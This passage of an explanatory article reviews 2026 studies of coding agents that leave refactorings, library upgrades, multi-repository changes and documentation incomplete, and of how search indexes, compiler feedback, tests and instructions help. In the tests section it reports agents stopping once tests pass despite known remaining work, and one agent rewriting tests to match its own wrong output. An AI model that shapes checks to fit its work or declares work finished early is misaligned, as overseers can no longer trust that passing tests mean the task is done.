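Shi and colleagues also counted the files that Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Kimi-K2.5 changed. About 90% of the developers' solutions changed 20 files or fewer, while about 90% of the agents' attempts changed 10 or fewer. The agents often edited the central files correctly but stopped before reaching outlying call sites, documentation, settings and test data. Some tasks may have a shorter solution than the developer's, so a low count isn't necessarily a mistake. But the gap was widest for the largest refactorings, where stopping early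 would matter most.

### Newer agents and wider changes

Agents from the second half of 2026 still leave parts of a change undone. Large projects keep their code in separate repositories, and *WideSWE* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 120 tasks that each required changes in at least two. GPT-5.6 Sol solved the most tasks, 42.5%, when it ran in OpenAI's Codex. In Anthropic's Claude Code, Claude Opus 5 solved 35.0% and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 32.5%.

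In 48 of GPT-5.6 Sol's 69 failures with Codex, at least one repository passed all the tests of the new behaviour while another did not. One task required the same feature in the monitoring company Sentry's Go, Python and Ruby software, but the agent added it only to the Go version.

The agent failed more often by making faulty edits than by forgetting a repository. Wang and colleagues read the records of the failed attempts and found that in 59% of them, the agent had edited every repository that needed work but still got something wrong, sometimes by making only part of the change in one of them. In 38%, it had overlooked a necessary change or wrongly dismissed it. About 91% of repositories still passed all the tests of their existing behaviour, so the agent did little damage elsewhere.

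Sometimes the changed fact lies outside the project. Most programs rely on libraries, code that other people maintain, and a new version of a library may behave differently. *Update from Hell* (Luo, He and colleagues, 2026) asked agents to upgrade a library and repair whatever broke, without telling them what would break. GPT-5.5 did best, completing 100 of 203 upgrades when run in GitHub's Copilot tool.

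The most common label was "incomplete migration", which applied to 36.5% of 1,262 failed attempts by three models. The percentage is approximate because the two language models that assigned the labels agreed only moderately before a third resolved their disagreements.

In one upgrade, a library for the code-hosting service GitLab changed its ID numbers from `int` to `int64`, a type that can hold large numbers on every system. Two agents running GPT-5.5 updated the part of the project that communicates with the library. But they left a helper function that converted the numbers back to `int`, so the rest of the project still received the old type.

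### What searches, compilers and tests catch

Better search can help agents find what they have to change. Ben Amor and colleagues gave agents an index of the codebase that kept whole functions together. Success on RefactorBench rose by an average of 9.5 percentage points across four models, and from 73% to 86% for Qwen3.6-flash. An index that cut the code into fixed-length pieces lowered that model's score to 57%. All four models were mid-priced, so stronger agents may gain less, and each model ran only once per task.

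An index can also help an agent find a function without showing it every place that uses the function. *How Should Agents See Code?* (2026) found that several kinds of code map failed for this reason on tasks that needed a replacement throughout the codebase. The maps also didn't help with settings files, because those contain no functions to list.

An out-of-date index can lead a model to write outdated code. Weng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Retrieval Hurts Code Completion*, took 17 functions whose inputs had changed and asked two small models to write a line calling each one. When the prompt contained only the old version of the function, Qwen2.5-Coder 7B wrote a call that fitted the old version in 15 cases, and GPT-4.1 mini did so in 13. Neither model did so when the prompt contained only the current version. With neither version in the prompt, the models also wrote no old calls,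 but each got only one call right.

Nothing indicated to the models that the old code was outdated, so these errors are better evidence about the search tool than about the models' reasoning. When the prompt contained both versions, without labels, the number of old calls fell to 4 for Qwen and 5 for GPT-4.1 mini, whichever version came first. A model choosing at random would have picked the old version about half the time, so the surrounding code may have contained some hint. The exact rates mean little because there were so few cases, all from Python projects, but dating each piece of code would be an easy precaution.

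Compilers can flag a missed change with an error message that gives the file and line. In a preliminary test on Java refactorings, Ben Amor and colleagues showed GPT-5 mini the compiler's messages and let it try again. The share of its attempts that compiled rose from 12% to 88%, and the share that passed every check from 20% to 85%. The results before and after this feedback come from different numbers of tasks (75 and 33), so some of the gain could be due to easier tasks. In Python, automatic warnings about the code raised success by only about 4 percentage points on average, perhaps because the language gives such tools less to check.

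Compilers only enforce the rules of the language. The GitLab helper compiled because converting `int64` to `int` is legal. In another upgrade that Luo and colleagues describe, a database library began reporting an error when a program added one to the largest number that a certain type can hold. No name or type had changed, so the old code still compiled, and only a test of that calculation could reveal the difference.

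Tests can catch changes in behaviour like this, but only those that somebody thought to test. Agents also tend to treat passing tests as a sign that the work is finished. In some of the failures that Wang and colleagues studied, the agent stopped once the tests passed in one repository, even though it had already identified work to do in another. Tests that the agent writes itself can repeat its misunderstanding. In another Sentry task, one program had to send structured error information to a second. The agent made the first program send plain text instead, and made both the second program and the tests expect plain text, so the tests could not reveal the mistake.

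A change can also pass every current test and cause trouble later. *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?* (2026) describes a project that was moving from Python 2 to Python 3, which no longer has the `xrange` function. The human developer defined a replacement once for the whole file. The agent rewrote only the uses that its task exercised, and passed. The developers' later code relied on the shared definition, and 8 of 10 tests failed in the agent's version. The comparison is a little unfair to the agent, because the later code built on the developer's solution, but the agent had still left `xrange` undefined.

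Instructions can make agents use these tools more thoroughly. Luo and colleagues wrote a short guide telling agents to read the library's migration notes, update affected code throughout the project, and test the result. With GPT-5.5, the guide raised the number of successful upgrades from 100 to about 115 in Copilot (15.0%) and from 99 to about 105 in Codex (6.1%). Copilot had consulted documentation in only 18 of its 203 original attempts.

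When Wang and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol work on one repository at a time, it made some changes that it had otherwise missed, but it could no longer see how related repositories handled the same feature. It solved 32 of 89 tasks instead of 36, with about three times as many requests to the model.

### Where no tool raises an alarm

A program still compiles when its help page describes the old behaviour, and tests seldom check the page. De Michele and Tantithamthavorn (2026), in *Documentation Drift in AI-Generated Pull Requests*, examined 29,669 pull requests that coding agents submitted to public projects between December 2024 and August 2025. In 63.2% of them, the agent changed code without changing any documentation file. The figure was 55.2% for new features and 77.5% for refactorings.

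Much of this is probably harmless. A refactoring shouldn't change what the program does, so its help pages may still be correct. The count also misses explanations inside the code, and De Michele and Tantithamthavorn had no comparable figure for human programmers. *From Agent Behaviour to Agent-Friendly Documentation* (2026) reports that agents changed documentation in 41.5% of cases, which is high compared with how often people update comments in code. But it found no instance of an agent checking the documentation against the code, so outdated statements may survive even in files that agents edit.

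One remedy for prose is to record the dependencies explicitly, for example in a fact graph. *LEDGER* (2026) describes an editing system that uses one to find the parts of a document related to each edit. Its tests include series of three to five interdependent edits and check whether cross-references remain valid. A reference to "Section 4" names the section it depends on, so a program can follow it much as a compiler follows a function call. The phrase "a few hundred items" has no such link to the number 215, so someone has to recognise the connection before the graph can record it. In Kruthof's test, the best model missed about 30% of connections like this one.
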